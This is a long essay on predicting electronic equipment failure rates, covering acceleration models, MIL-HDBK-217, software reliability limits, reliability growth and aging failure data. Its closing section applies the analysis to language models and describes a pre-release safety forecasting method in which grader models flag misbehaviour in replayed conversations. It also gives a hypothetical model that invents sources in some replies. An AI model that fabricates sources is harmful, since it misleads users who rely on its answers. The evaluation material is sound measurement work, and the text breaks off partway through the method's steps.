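Escobar and Meeker's work on metal springs shows the same ambiguity in real data. Engineers had compressed springs by different distances, in tests that stopped at five million cycles. The statisticians then estimated the number of cycles by which 10% of springs would fail at a smaller compression. The estimate was 900 million cycles if they assumed that life depends on the logarithm of the distance, and 84 million if they used the distance itself. The logarithm fitted somewhat better, but the data could not rule out the alternative. The engineers preferred the logarithm because of their experience with similar materials and the same failure mode. Escobar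 and Meeker note that designing for the shorter life would be conservative.

### One temperature factor for many mechanisms

MIL-HDBK-217 has a single temperature factor for each type of chip, which for the digital CMOS chips on the control board corresponds to an activation energy of 0.35 eV. At that energy, one hour at 125 °C counts as nine hours at 55 °C, whereas a manufacturer who assumes 0.7 eV counts it as 78. Under the handbook's assumption, the 77 devices would support a limit of about 1,350 FIT instead of 153. When an engineer uses a manufacturer's test result to update a handbook rate, the result and the rate may therefore depend on incompatible assumptions about temperature.

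Peter and colleagues object that the handbooks derived from 217 do not consider actual failure modes or mechanisms. The handbooks use one factor for the whole die to cover electromigration, oxide breakdown and every other process that heat affects, although these processes respond to heat very differently. Cooling a chip from 80 °C to 60 °C halves the rate of a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.35 eV but cuts the rate of one with 1.2 eV elevenfold. The same cooling does nothing for a solder joint that cracks because the equipment warms up and cools down. A designer cannot tell from the handbooks which of these effects to expect.

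Designers of military aircraft nevertheless used the merged factor to set temperature limits. The Comanche helicopter had a limit of 65 °C, and reliability allocations led to a limit of 60 °C for the junctions in the F-22 fighter's electronics. Electronics Cooling quotes Boeing as saying that the supposed relation between junction temperature and reliability "lacks solid foundational data".

Defenders of the handbook can reply that a separate activation energy for each mechanism is often unavailable. To measure one, a laboratory has to make enough parts fail at several temperatures and then identify what broke each one. An engineer also has to know what share of a particular chip's failures each mechanism causes, and chip makers keep their process data confidential. A single factor is less risky when it comes from field records. If the parts in those records ran at 40 °C to 80 °C, a prediction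 for 60 °C interpolates between known results, and an average over several mechanisms may be close enough. This defence is weaker for a new chip with a different mix of mechanisms, or at temperatures outside the records.

Chip makers have less excuse for merging failure mechanisms because they have the data to treat them separately. *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models*, from the industry consortium International SEMATECH, gives a separate acceleration model for each common failure mechanism of integrated circuits and a method for converting test results into FIT for conditions such as those in an office. The consortium warns that its list is not meant to be complete.

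### What makes an extrapolation credible

Supporters of physics of failure have given some of the clearest warnings against ready-made acceleration factors. Caruso and Dasgupta (1998), in *A Fundamental Overview of Accelerated-Testing Analytic Models*, tell engineers that no "magic" model gives a part's life simply, conveniently and accurately. Escobar and Meeker want acceleration factors to be justified by detailed knowledge of how the stress affects the failure mechanism, though they admit that engineers often lack this knowledge and the time to acquire it. At a minimum, the test has to produce the same failure mode as field use, and checking this requires opening the failed units and comparing them with units returned by customers.

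Testing at three or more stress levels lets an engineer check whether the results depart from the expected line, as they did for the mylar insulation. But this check detects only large departures, and usually only at high stress. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data seldom give useful information about whether the model holds near normal use. They recommend choosing simple models with the right shape over elaborate ones, and repeating the calculation with different assumptions to see how much the answer changes, as they did with the springs.

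The most direct remedy is to extrapolate less. Escobar and Meeker quote R. A. Evans, who wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 are "not unreasonable" but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination". A strict limit of 10 would rule out the satellite maker's eight-month test. The limit is a rule of thumb, and a well-understood mechanism can justify a larger factor, but the result of a milder test depends less on the assumed energy. The table compares the 1,000-hour test with one in which the same number of devices run at 85 °C for a year, again without a failure.

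| Assumed E_a | Limit after 1,000 hours at 125 °C | Limit after one year at 85 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 990 FIT | 415 FIT |
| 0.7 eV | 153 FIT | 171 FIT |
| 1.0 eV | 24 FIT | 70 FIT |

At 0.7 eV, the two tests are about equally informative. The range of limits shrinks from 42-fold to sixfold, but the test takes nearly nine times as long.

Milder tests also produce fewer failures. Engineers tested generator insulation designed for 120 volts per millimetre, running 15 specimens at each of five levels from 170 to 220 for nine months. None failed at 170, so the estimate of how life depends on voltage came largely from the higher levels. Life varied with about the inverse ninth power of the voltage, which implies that the insulation would last 23 times as long at 120 volts per millimetre as at 170. With a seventh power the factor would be 11, and with an eleventh power 46.

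Testing at the temperature of normal use avoids the need to extrapolate across temperature, but engineers must still extrapolate over time. Engineers tested one electronic device at 10 °C, its intended operating temperature, as well as at 40, 60 and 80 °C. At 80 °C, 14 of 15 units failed, but at 10 °C none of 30 did. The test at 10 °C would have exposed a gross error in the model, but at 95% confidence it shows only that fewer than about 10% of units fail during the test period. A manufacturer can keep such a sample running after sales begin. The results will come too late for the customer's first order of spares, but they may reveal a slow failure mechanism before most of the units in service reach the same age.

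## Failures caused by design, manufacturing and software

Accelerated tests and handbook failure rates concern hardware that breaks, but equipment also fails because a designer chose the wrong part, a factory soldered a joint badly, a programmer made a mistake or a customer's specification left something out. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, therefore distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures.

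A random hardware failure results from degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure results from a fault in the specification, design, manufacture, software or operating instructions, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Replacing the failed unit with an identical one doesn't prevent this, because the new unit has the same fault.

The standard requires engineers to calculate the rate of dangerous random failures and compare it with a target. For continuous operation at the highest safety level, the target is less than one failure in 100 million hours. The standard treats the rate of systematic failures as impossible to predict accurately, so for these it instead prescribes methods of design, review and testing, which become stricter at higher safety levels.

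Summing failure rates over a parts list covers mainly random failures, because the list has no entries for design, manufacturing or software errors. The handbook rates do include a few systematic failures, since a repairer may record a capacitor as the cause of a failure when the designer had overloaded it. But a wrong requirement or a software fault usually leaves no broken part to record.

Systematic failures can look random to users. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015) explains that code responds the same way each time it performs the same operation, but the times at which users need that operation vary. (A trained neural network that always misreads the same image also fails systematically.) If one input in ten million triggers a fault and a system handles 1,000 inputs an hour, it will fail about once every 10,000 hours. For a customer whose work produces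 the triggering input a hundred times as often, the same program will fail about every 100 hours. Engineers call the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use its operational profile, and a software failure rate is meaningful only for a stated profile.

Shared faults also make back-up units less useful. If each of two independent channels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a mission, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. If 1% of each channel's failures come from a fault that both contain, the chance rises to about 1 in a million. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had two inertial reference units that ran the same software, reused from Ariane 4. Neither unit had a hardware fault, but both shut down within a tenth of a second of each other because a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed was too large for the program to convert. The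 rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight.

### What makes electronic systems fail

The most quoted breakdown of failures by cause comes from Denson and the Reliability Analysis Center. *MIL-HDBK-217 vs. HALT/HASS*, a 2000 article in Electronic Design by two engineers at the instrument maker Anritsu, lists all eight categories.

| Cause | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | A part does not perform its function | 22% |
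| No defect | Nobody can reproduce the reported failure | 20% |
| Manufacturing | Something went wrong in production | 15% |
| Induced | Someone or something applied an outside stress | 12% |
| Design | The design was inadequate | 9% |
| Wear-out | A wear-out mechanism caused the failure | 9% |
| Software | A software fault caused the failure | 9% |
| System management | Someone misinterpreted the system's requirements | 4% |

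Peter and colleagues reprint Denson's figures in a shorter table. They combine wear-out, software and system management into "other", at 22%, and leave out the 20% with no defect, so the figures add up to only 80%. Their second column, from a 1994 survey by Pecht and Nash, attributes 16% of failures to parts, 21% to design, 18% to manufacturing and 17% to other causes, a total of 72%. They do not explain the missing 28%, which may also be failures that nobody could reproduce.

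Parts account for 28% of Denson's total when the unreproduced failures are excluded, and for 22% of the failures listed in the Pecht and Nash column. The shares for design differ more, at 9% in Denson's survey and 21% in Pecht and Nash's. Some of that difference may reflect how analysts assign causes. If a tantalum capacitor fails because the designer ran it at 80% of its rated voltage, one analyst may blame the part and another the design.

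If parts cause 22% of all removals, perfect parts would prevent only that 22%, or 31% if they also never wore out. By contrast, changing from commercial to grade S parts cut the predicted failure rate of the small control board 155-fold.

The share of failures caused by parts has fallen over time. Peter and colleagues cite a review of field returns in which parts caused about half the failures of certain avionics systems in 1971, and a 1990 analysis in which their share was almost negligible. Better parts alone could explain this fall, even if design did not get worse. If parts cause 50 of 100 failures and then become 20 times more reliable while nothing else changes, their share falls to about 5%.

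The Anritsu engineers illustrate the gap with a 338-component mobile-radio board. MIL-HDBK-217 predicted 1.934 failures per million hours, almost all of them from transistors and tantalum capacitors. In the field, the board had 19 failures in 4.44 million hours, or 4.274 per million. The engineers attribute the whole difference to causes that the handbook omits, which would follow only if the handbook's rates for the parts were correct. They do not report what caused the 19 failures. If parts caused 22% of them, as in Denson's breakdown, the parts failed at about 0.94 per million hours. The handbook's prediction would then have been about twice the actual rate of part failures, even though it was less than half the board's total failure rate.

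Errors in the part failure rates can partly cancel the effect of omitted causes, so a prediction may match field results by accident. In *A new system-reliability assessment methodology*, Denson, Keene and Caroli (1998) tried to include the omitted causes by adjusting a base estimate with process grades, which later became part of 217Plus.

The share of failures attributed to each cause also depends on the kind of system and on what an analyst counts. Kuhn (1997) measured how much each cause contributed to total downtime in the US public telephone network. Overloads caused 44%, acts of nature 18%, mistakes by telephone company staff 14% and software errors only 2%. The average software failure still affected a similar number of customers (118,000) to the average hardware failure (96,000). A prediction based on the reliability of each switch would have missed the overloads, which can occur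 when every switch is working.

### What physics of failure can add

Physics of failure can predict some systematic failures, such as solder joints that crack early in every unit because the designer chose an unsuitable board or the factory made the joints too short.

Even a physical analysis that predicted every failure in Denson's data attributed to parts, wear-out, design, manufacturing and outside stress would cover only 67% of the total. The other third consists of software failures, system management failures and reported failures where no defect was found. Some in the last group may be real, such as a cracked joint that loses contact only when warm, and a physical model could help explain those.

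In practice the analysis would cover less than 67%. It cannot predict how often a technician will drop a unit or an assembler will fit the wrong part. Mistakes in the requirements also cause errors in its predictions. Suppose a specification gives a daily temperature swing of 40 °C, but customers mount the product where the swing is 80 °C. With the Norris-Landzberg exponent of 1.9, the solder joints will last little more than a quarter as long as calculated, even if the model is accurate for the specified conditions.

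Physics-of-failure methods cannot model software failures because programs do not fatigue or corrode. An unchanged copy contains the same faults after ten years as on its first day. Engineers therefore have to estimate a program's failure rate from tests or use.

### Testing software for very low failure rates

Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets this target. By the zero-failure bound of about 3/T, the software would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure.

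| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time with 100 copies running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

One copy of the program would have to run for about 340,000 years to demonstrate the rate in the last row. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement from 3 billion to 4.7 billion hours. Correcting the fault would create a new program, so strictly the count would have to start again.

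Computers can run some software much faster than real time. With 1,000 computers that each simulated 100 hours of flight per hour, the test would take about three and a half years. But the simulation would have to reproduce the operational profile down to events that occur once in a billion hours, including combinations of weather, sensor faults and pilot actions that nobody has seen. The testers would also need a way to recognise every wrong output.

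Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system could outvote a version that failed. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested 27 versions of one program and found that versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Using different versions can still improve reliability, but showing that the improvement is large enough for the billion-hour target would require roughly the testing that engineers had hoped to avoid.

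Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. As in the SR-332 calculation, the earlier belief can be worth a failures in b hours. After T further hours without a failure, the probability of surviving the next t hours is

P = [(b + T)/(b + T + t)]^a

If an engineer starts with almost no knowledge, *a* can be 1 and *b* close to zero, and the formula becomes *T*/(*T* + *t*). A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing then has a 50% chance of running for another 10,000 without failing. Its chance of running for another billion is about 1 in 100,000.

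Prior evidence can raise these probabilities, but it has to supply nearly all of the confidence. For 10,000 failure-free hours to justify an expected rate of one failure in a billion hours, the engineer's prior belief would have to be equivalent to observing one failure in 999,990,000 hours, so the test would contribute 0.001% of the total hours.

Evidence strong enough to justify such a belief is hard to find. An earlier program's good record shows that the team is competent, but the new program has different faults. Careful development probably reduces the number of faults, although nobody has enough data to show that a given process delivers one failure in a billion hours rather than one in ten million. A mathematical proof can establish that code meets its specification, which is strong evidence against one kind of fault, but the specification can still be wrong, as the solder example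 showed for hardware.

An engineer might instead argue that a very simple program has no dangerous faults. At the target failure rate, an aircraft that flies 60,000 hours over its life has a 1 in 17,000 chance of such a failure. To meet the target by this argument alone, the engineer would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the program had no dangerous faults.

Service experience is more convincing if the program and its use stay the same. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 150 million hours in ten years. If the software causes no dangerous failure in that time, the 95% upper limit on its rate of dangerous failures is one in 50 million hours. This is strong evidence, but the limit is still 20 times the target, and the regulator had to decide ten years earlier.

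A program may well be safe, failing less than once in a billion hours, even though nobody could have demonstrated this in advance. The limits matter much less for ordinary products. A manufacturer can show a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours by testing 100 copies for about two weeks, provided that the test inputs resemble those in use.

### Testing to find faults

Some engineers conclude that effort spent predicting failure rates would be better spent finding and removing faults. Reliabilityweb's *Introduction to Reliability Engineering* ranks preventing and correcting failures above estimating reliability, which comes last in its list of objectives. A writer on Accendo Reliability claims that there is little if any field evidence that verified failures correlate with predicted rates. The radio test and the Army survey give this claim some support, but it is too strong, because the Air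 Force's 1968 comparison found a clear correlation for digital equipment.

According to Electronic Design, engineers running a highly accelerated life test (HALT) raise the stress in steps, well beyond the conditions of shipping, storage and use, until the product fails. They then make a temporary repair and raise the stress again until something else fails. They repeat this until they have found the operating limit, where the product stops working properly, and the destruct limit, where the stress damages it permanently.

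The manufacturer can then use these limits to set up a highly accelerated stress screen (HASS) for production units. Suppose a product with a specified maximum of 50 °C stops working at 85 °C and suffers permanent damage at 110 °C. A first screen at a temperature between the operating and destruct limits, such as 95 °C, turns hidden defects into visible ones. A second screen between the specified maximum and the operating limit, such as 70 °C, detects them while the product can run. Engineers then analyse the failures and correct the process.

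A physics-of-failure analysis requires someone to list the failure mechanisms in advance, but HALT can reveal a loose connector or a badly supported component without such a list. It also tests the assembled product, so it can expose design and manufacturing faults that a parts list leaves out. But heat and vibration will not reveal a misunderstood requirement, and they will expose a software fault only if the test also happens to produce the inputs that trigger it. The Anritsu engineers therefore go too far when they say that HALT can eliminate the unpredictable causes of field failures. Their article gives no field failure rates for similar products with and without HALT, so it does not show how much the method improves reliability.

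### Reliability growth

The US Defense Department's traditional approach is to test, analyse and fix. Engineers run a complete system, find the cause of each failure, change the design and test again to confirm the repair and check for new faults. The most frequent failures tend to appear first, so early corrections usually bring the largest gains.

In 1964 J. T. Duane plotted failures in development tests of aircraft accessories and found that the cumulative number of failures followed a nearly straight line against test time when both axes were logarithmic. Larry Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model, which the National Research Council describes as the standard one in defence acquisition. The expected number of failures by cumulative test time T is μT^β, and the failure rate at that time is

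λ(T) = μβT^(β−1)

The constant μ sets the scale. As testing continues, the failure rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. The equation looks like the Weibull hazard rate, but T is the total test time of a changing design, not the age of one unit. In the model, the finished system has a constant failure rate of λ(T) if testing stops at T, so wear-out is not included.

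Suppose a system has 10 failures in its first 100 test hours and β is 0.6, which makes μ about 0.63.

| Cumulative test hours | Expected failures so far | Current MTBF |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 40 | 42 hours |
| 10,000 | 158 | 105 hours |

Each tenfold increase in test time multiplies the MTBF by about 2.5. At that rate, reaching an MTBF of 1,000 hours would take 2.8 million hours of testing. Growth models therefore do not solve the problem of demonstrating very low failure rates, as Butler and Finelli also found.

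The model's forecasts are uncertain even when its form is right. With 40 failures in 1,000 hours and an estimated β of 0.6, an approximate 95% interval for β is 0.41 to 0.79. Across that interval, the forecast MTBF after 10,000 hours ranges from about 50 to 240 hours.

The model's form is also doubtful. It assumes that reliability improves continuously during a test, but reliability improves in steps, when engineers change the design. The model also treats all test hours as equivalent. If engineers fix the faults that appear in a cold test and then move the system to a hot chamber, its failure rate may rise although it now has fewer faults. Reliability can also appear to decline when realistic field tests follow gentle laboratory tests.

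A second model treats each failure mode separately and reduces its rate when engineers correct it. Suppose a system has 20 failures per 1,000 hours, 15 from modes found in testing and five from modes not yet found. If experts judge the corrections to be 80% effective, the known modes will cause three failures and the total will fall to eight, an MTBF of 125 hours. An analyst who ignored the unseen modes would calculate 333 hours. The effectiveness figure is a judgement, so a programme manager who needs to show progress has a reason to choose a high one.

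The National Research Council's panel considered reliability growth models reasonable for planning how much testing to do and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It did not support using them to forecast future reliability without thorough validation, which it expected would regularly show that the models cannot predict beyond the very near future.

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) found that testing had not made up for poor design. It contrasts commercial companies, which try to design in high reliability from the start, with the Defense Department, which has relied on long system tests to raise low initial reliability. It traces many of the shortfalls in operational tests to problems already present in the earliest development tests, and adds that late corrections can cause new problems where parts of a system connect. The report recommends several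 methods for use early in design, including fault trees and physics of failure, and considers MIL-HDBK-217 invalid and inaccurate.

### The buyer's need for a number

Finding faults does not establish whether a product is good enough to buy. The panel itself wanted contracts to include a mandatory reliability requirement that could be measured and tested. Commercial manufacturers bear most of the cost of an unreliable product through warranty claims and lost sales, but the government commits to large purchases before defects become apparent. Without a numerical requirement in the contract, it would have little basis for refusing delivery.

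For a complex system, tests can supply that number late in development. In one planning curve that the panel reproduces, the goal is a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 90 hours at the end of development testing. The expected MTBF drops to 81 hours in operational tests, where soldiers and realistic conditions reveal new faults. Demonstrating the required 65 hours with 95% confidence would take about 195 hours of testing without a failure. However, a system with a true MTBF of 81 hours would have only a 9% chance of running that long without a failure, so the planners need a longer test that allows some failures.

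This does not help a buyer who has to order spares or choose a supplier from drawings. The best evidence for those decisions is probably the record of a similar system from the same company, because it includes failures caused by design, manufacturing and software as well as by parts. The estimate will be rough, and the buyer has to be willing to act on it. All 52 major defence systems in the test reports from 2006 to 2011 went into full-rate production, including the half that had missed their required reliability.

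## Whether failure data goes out of date before it can be used

A company's failure record for an earlier product is often the best evidence about a new one, but it takes years to build up, and the parts may change in the meantime. More reliable parts lengthen the wait, because engineers need a certain number of failures to estimate a failure rate. Manufacturers also replace many parts sooner than they once did.

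### How long ten failures take

A part with a failure rate of 10 FIT fails ten times in a billion device-hours. Accumulating that many hours in one year would take about 114,000 units running continuously. Even then the estimate would be rough, since ten failures give a 95% interval of about 4.8 to 18 FIT. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes nearly 100 failures, or almost ten billion device-hours.

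Customers buy products gradually, which adds to the delay. Suppose a company sells 5,000 units a month for three years, and each unit contains one copy of the part and runs continuously.

| Failure rate | Device-hours for ten failures | Units needed to get there in a year | Time after launch in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 FIT | 25 million | 2,900 | 4 months |
| 100 FIT | 100 million | 11,400 | 7 months |
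| 10 FIT | 1 billion | 114,000 | 23 months |
| 1 FIT | 10 billion | 1.14 million | 94 months |

The first row uses the rate that MIL-HDBK-217A gave every integrated circuit in 1965. In the last row, the tenth failure comes nearly five years after the company has stopped selling the product. Peter and colleagues put the life cycle of products such as computers and mobile phones, from conception to discontinuation, at two to five years. (Companies that replace an AI model every few months have even less time to count its failures.)

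The shortage is less severe for simple parts. A board with 100 identical resistors and one processor accumulates resistor-hours 100 times as fast as processor-hours. Handbook compilers can also pool data on similar parts from many manufacturers, but the resulting failure rate is an average across good and bad manufacturers and old and new designs.

### How far the handbook fell behind

Cushing and colleagues estimated in 1993 that new devices were missing from the handbook for their first five to eight years, but they did not show how they arrived at this figure. If they were right, many commercial products would have left the market before the handbook had rates for their newest parts. Military equipment stays in service much longer, so a late rate could still help its owner order spares, though it would come too late to help the designer.

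Parts that the handbook did cover could also change quickly. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* reports that the handbook's compilers cut their complexity factor for memory chips twentyfold, while Bellcore cut its own rates for these chips by a factor of two to four. Predictions for the same hardware could therefore differ widely. For a board with 70 memory chips of 64K in a controlled room at 40 °C, different handbooks predicted from 700 to 4,240,460 FIT, according to Electronics Cooling. The lower figure allows 10 FIT for each chip, and the higher one means the board would fail about every ten days.

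The handbook's last technical changes were in 1995, and its data has aged since then. In 2007 the Navy planned a revision that would have kept the models and replaced the data. According to NSWC Crane's *MIL-HDBK-217 Revision Status* (2008), data collection was the "Top Priority". The Navy's team asked component makers and system integrators for field returns and test results through newsletters, a flyer and conference presentations, and arranged for an information centre to remove anything that identified the source. Forty-five people volunteered for the working group. However, Intertek Inform's *MIL-HDBK-217 Revision F Notice 1* (2022) still lists revision F as current, with a one-page validation notice from 2022 that is too short for new tables of failure rates.

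Chip technology changed a great deal over the same period. Peter and colleagues give a typical feature size of about 500 nanometres at the time of the last revision and 22 nanometres for chips on sale when they wrote. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025) reports that TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, has since reached its 2-nanometre generation. The three figures are not directly comparable because such labels now identify generations of technology rather than the physical size of every feature, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* explains. The newest generation also changed the transistor's structure and, according to TechSpot, is TSMC's first in which the gate completely surrounds the channel that carries the current.

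TSMC plans to start mass production of the next major generation, A14, in the second half of 2028, according to *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If a handbook took five to eight years to cover the 2-nanometre chips, its failure rates would appear between 2030 and 2033, two to five years after A14 was due to enter mass production.

Some parts change more slowly. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 8% of its wafer revenue from its 2-nanometre process and still earned 21% from processes older than the 7-nanometre generation. Most boards also carry many more resistors and capacitors than processors. Old data are probably a much smaller problem for a film resistor than for a chip on the same board.

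### Parts without an entry

Critics have listed many parts that the handbook lacks, but some of their examples are wrong. Peter and colleagues name lithium-ion batteries, supercapacitors, niobium capacitors and insulated-gate bipolar transistors (IGBTs), which switch large currents in motor drives and power supplies. Manufacturers were selling IGBTs in the 1980s, so Peter and colleagues are mistaken in saying that they had not been invented at the time of the last revision, and IGBTs are a better example of slow coverage than of new technology. Peter and colleagues also list surface-mounted tantalum capacitors, but PPI's *Military Handbook- Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment (Notice of Change)* shows that the 1995 notice added models for chip capacitors, which are surface-mounted. The avionics critique lists MOSFETs, the most common type of transistor, as missing, but revision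 F has models for silicon field-effect transistors, which include MOSFETs.

The gap in packaging is more serious. The handbook's package data came from chips with rows or grids of pins, which designers have rarely chosen for new products since 2003. It has no separate models for ball grid arrays, which connect to the board through solder balls under the chip, or for packages with several stacked chips.

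The Department of Defense anticipated part of the problem. It advised engineers that they could extrapolate from the existing models for gradual changes in technology, but that revolutionary changes "may defy analysis". Contractors could substitute a failure rate from another source, but for a new part they might have no data to support it. NSWC Crane hoped an updated handbook would leave fewer people "questionably modifying 217" with their own correction factors.

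Extrapolation can go badly wrong even when the trend looks smooth. In revision F, the complexity factor C₁ for a CMOS logic chip rises from 0.020 at 1,000 gates to 0.29 at 60,000. Extending this trend to a processor with a billion gates would give a C₁ of about 170 and, at 50 °C with the quality factor for commercial parts, a predicted MTBF of about three months. The handbook doesn't permit this calculation, since it has a separate model for chips with more than 60,000 gates, but the 13-second prediction for memory chips came from the same kind of extrapolation.

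Engineers who cannot extrapolate usually take the entry for the nearest older part. Suppose a new capacitor has a true failure rate of 10 FIT, and the nearest entry, for its predecessor, gives 100 FIT. A rival type has a correct entry of 50 FIT. The rival therefore has the lower predicted failure rate, but it will fail five times as often as the new capacitor. If military designers avoid the new capacitor for this reason, military field data on it will accumulate more slowly, which delays the correction.

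The nearest entry can also make a new part look more reliable than it is. Boeing used lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner, and regulators grounded the fleet in 2013 after two of the batteries overheated. An engineer who had borrowed a failure rate from an older type of battery would have left out thermal runaway, in which a lithium-ion cell heats itself faster than it can cool.

### Whether mechanisms outlast devices

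Advocates of physics of failure reply that the same failure mechanisms persist from one generation of devices to the next, so their models apply to new parts from the start. Electromigration supports this argument, because designers still have to check for it decades after chip makers found it in aluminium lines. According to *TSMC подготовила 1,4-нм техпроцесс A14 к проектированию чипов* (2026), a Russian news report, TSMC was still certifying Siemens's software for analysing electromigration and voltage drop in A14 chips and expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

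The certification also shows the limits of the argument. TSMC and its software suppliers have to repeat such work for each new process, because the form of the equation may carry over while its constants do not. Suppose a laboratory tests metal lines at ten times their working current density. Under Black's equation, the lines should last 100 times as long in use as in the test if the exponent is 2, but only ten times as long if it is 1. An engineer who used an old metal's exponent for a new metal could therefore misjudge its lifetime by a factor of ten. Laboratories also had to fit new constants when manufacturers changed to lead-free solder. For gate oxides, even the form of the equation did not carry over from thick layers to thin ones.

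Smaller dimensions can also make a minor failure mechanism important. The avionics critique predicts that chips with features below 100 nanometres will have more failure mechanisms than earlier ones. An aerospace research group has funded models of several, including hot-carrier injection, in which fast electrons lodge in the gate's insulator, and negative bias temperature instability, in which heat and voltage slowly shift the point at which a transistor switches. Engineers had known about both effects for decades, but they mattered less in older chips, so a list of mechanisms drawn up for those chips could have left them out. The critique also warns that chips could have a mean service life below ten years if manufacturers shrink them without analysing reliability. It gives no field data for this, but if it is right, old failure rates would underestimate failures in equipment that has to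 last 20 years.

Data on mechanisms therefore go out of date too, but laboratories can replace them much faster than a handbook can be updated. A 1,000-hour stress test takes six weeks, and NASA notes that the semiconductor industry already uses a standard set of stress tests to qualify new or changed products. However, a part usually passes these tests if none of the samples fails, so a manufacturer who needs the constants has to keep testing until enough parts break.

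### Device-hours from connected fleets

Companies that run or monitor large fleets can collect device-hours quickly. The 344,196 disk drives in Backblaze's figures for 2025 would together run for about three billion hours in a year. If each drive contained one part with a failure rate of 10 FIT, about 30 of those parts would fail that year. Fifty million phones that were always on would reach 1.2 billion device-hours in a day.

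Connected products can also automatically supply details that older failure records often lacked, such as each unit's conditions of use and the running hours of units that have not failed. The Navy's team had to ask companies for such records in 2008. Manufacturers and operators now own this data for many products, but they have little reason to give it to the compilers of a public handbook.

A fleet's records seldom identify the part that failed. At Backblaze's failure rate, the 30 failed parts would be among nearly 4,700 failed drives, and someone would have to open the drives to find them. A phone that stops sending data may have broken, or its owner may have stopped using it.

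The age of the fleet is a harder limit than a shortage of failures, which a larger fleet can make up for. A billion device-hours from phones on their first day give a precise failure rate for new phones but no information about their third year. A manufacturer who wants to know about wear-out in year five has to wait five years, extrapolate from accelerated tests or use the record of an older product.

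### When a predecessor is similar enough

Bayesian updating can use a predecessor's failure record to help predict a new product's reliability, but 217Plus requires the two products to be similar in technology, design and manufacturing, and whether they are similar enough is largely left to the engineer's judgement. Physics of failure can make that judgement more specific, because the engineer can ask whether anything has changed at the places where the old product failed.

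TSMC plans to let customers move an A14 design to its later A13 process and save about 6% of the chip's area without changing their design process. For a further 5% gain in energy efficiency, customers have to re-engineer a metal layer and change the shape of the transistors' active regions. Much of the A14 failure data would probably still apply after the move alone, but after the re-engineering, the old data on electromigration in that metal layer would be a poor guide, even though the two chips might do exactly the same job.

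Failure data must also come from similar conditions of use. Electronics Cooling describes a Westinghouse radar that was used in a fighter, in a bomber and at the top of a ship's mast. Each version had its own configuration and packaging, so a good record in the bomber would have been weak evidence that the ship's version was reliable.

An engineer can often reuse part of an old product's failure record. Suppose the old product had eight failures per million hours, three of them caused by the power supply. If only the power supply is new, the engineer can keep the rate of five for everything else and needs a new estimate only for the power supply. This works only if someone recorded the cause of each failure.

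The weight of the old record also matters. Suppose a part had 30 failures in three billion hours, or 10 FIT, and a factory change then raised its true failure rate to 50 FIT. In their first year, 20,000 units of the new version run for a total of 175 million hours, and nine fail.

| Weight given to the old record | Updated rate |
|---|---|
| All 30 failures in 3 billion hours | 12 FIT |
| Equivalent to 1 failure in 100 million hours | 36 FIT |
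| None | 51 FIT |

An engineer using the full record would hardly notice that the part had become five times worse. A simple check before combining the data would reveal the problem. At 10 FIT, the engineer would expect fewer than two failures in the first year, and the chance of nine or more is about 1 in 10,000.

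## Predicting the failure rate of an AI model from its past behaviour

A learned system, such as a large language model, gets its behaviour from training on data, which sets the values of billions of numbers called weights. Like other software, weights do not wear out. Identical copies of a model share every fault, so the model's failures are systematic in the sense of IEC 61508.

Such a system still has a failure rate because two things vary. Users send different inputs, with probabilities given by the operational profile. The model also usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. If p(x) is the probability of a bad reply to input x, and inputs come from a profile D, the failure rate is the average of p(x) over that profile:

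r = E_{x∼D}[p(x)]

The failure rate is the number of failures per reply, not per hour. Suppose a model invents a source in 1% of its replies to legal questions and in 0.01% of its other replies. If legal questions make up 1% of the traffic, the failure rate is about 20 per 100,000 replies. If lawyers start using the product and that share rises to 5%, the same model's failure rate triples to about 60 per 100,000.

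The average also doesn't show how failures are spread across questions. At 10 failures per 100,000 replies, one question in 10,000 might always get a bad reply, or every question might carry a 1 in 10,000 risk. In the first case, neither asking again nor using a back-up copy of the model ever helps, whereas in the second, a user who asks again will almost certainly get a good reply.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

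The strongest evidence that a developer can forecast such rates comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which published a method called Deployment Simulation in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, strip out identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
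2. Have the candidate model write the next reply in place of the old one.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count each listed kind with a fixed grader, which is another language model with written instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

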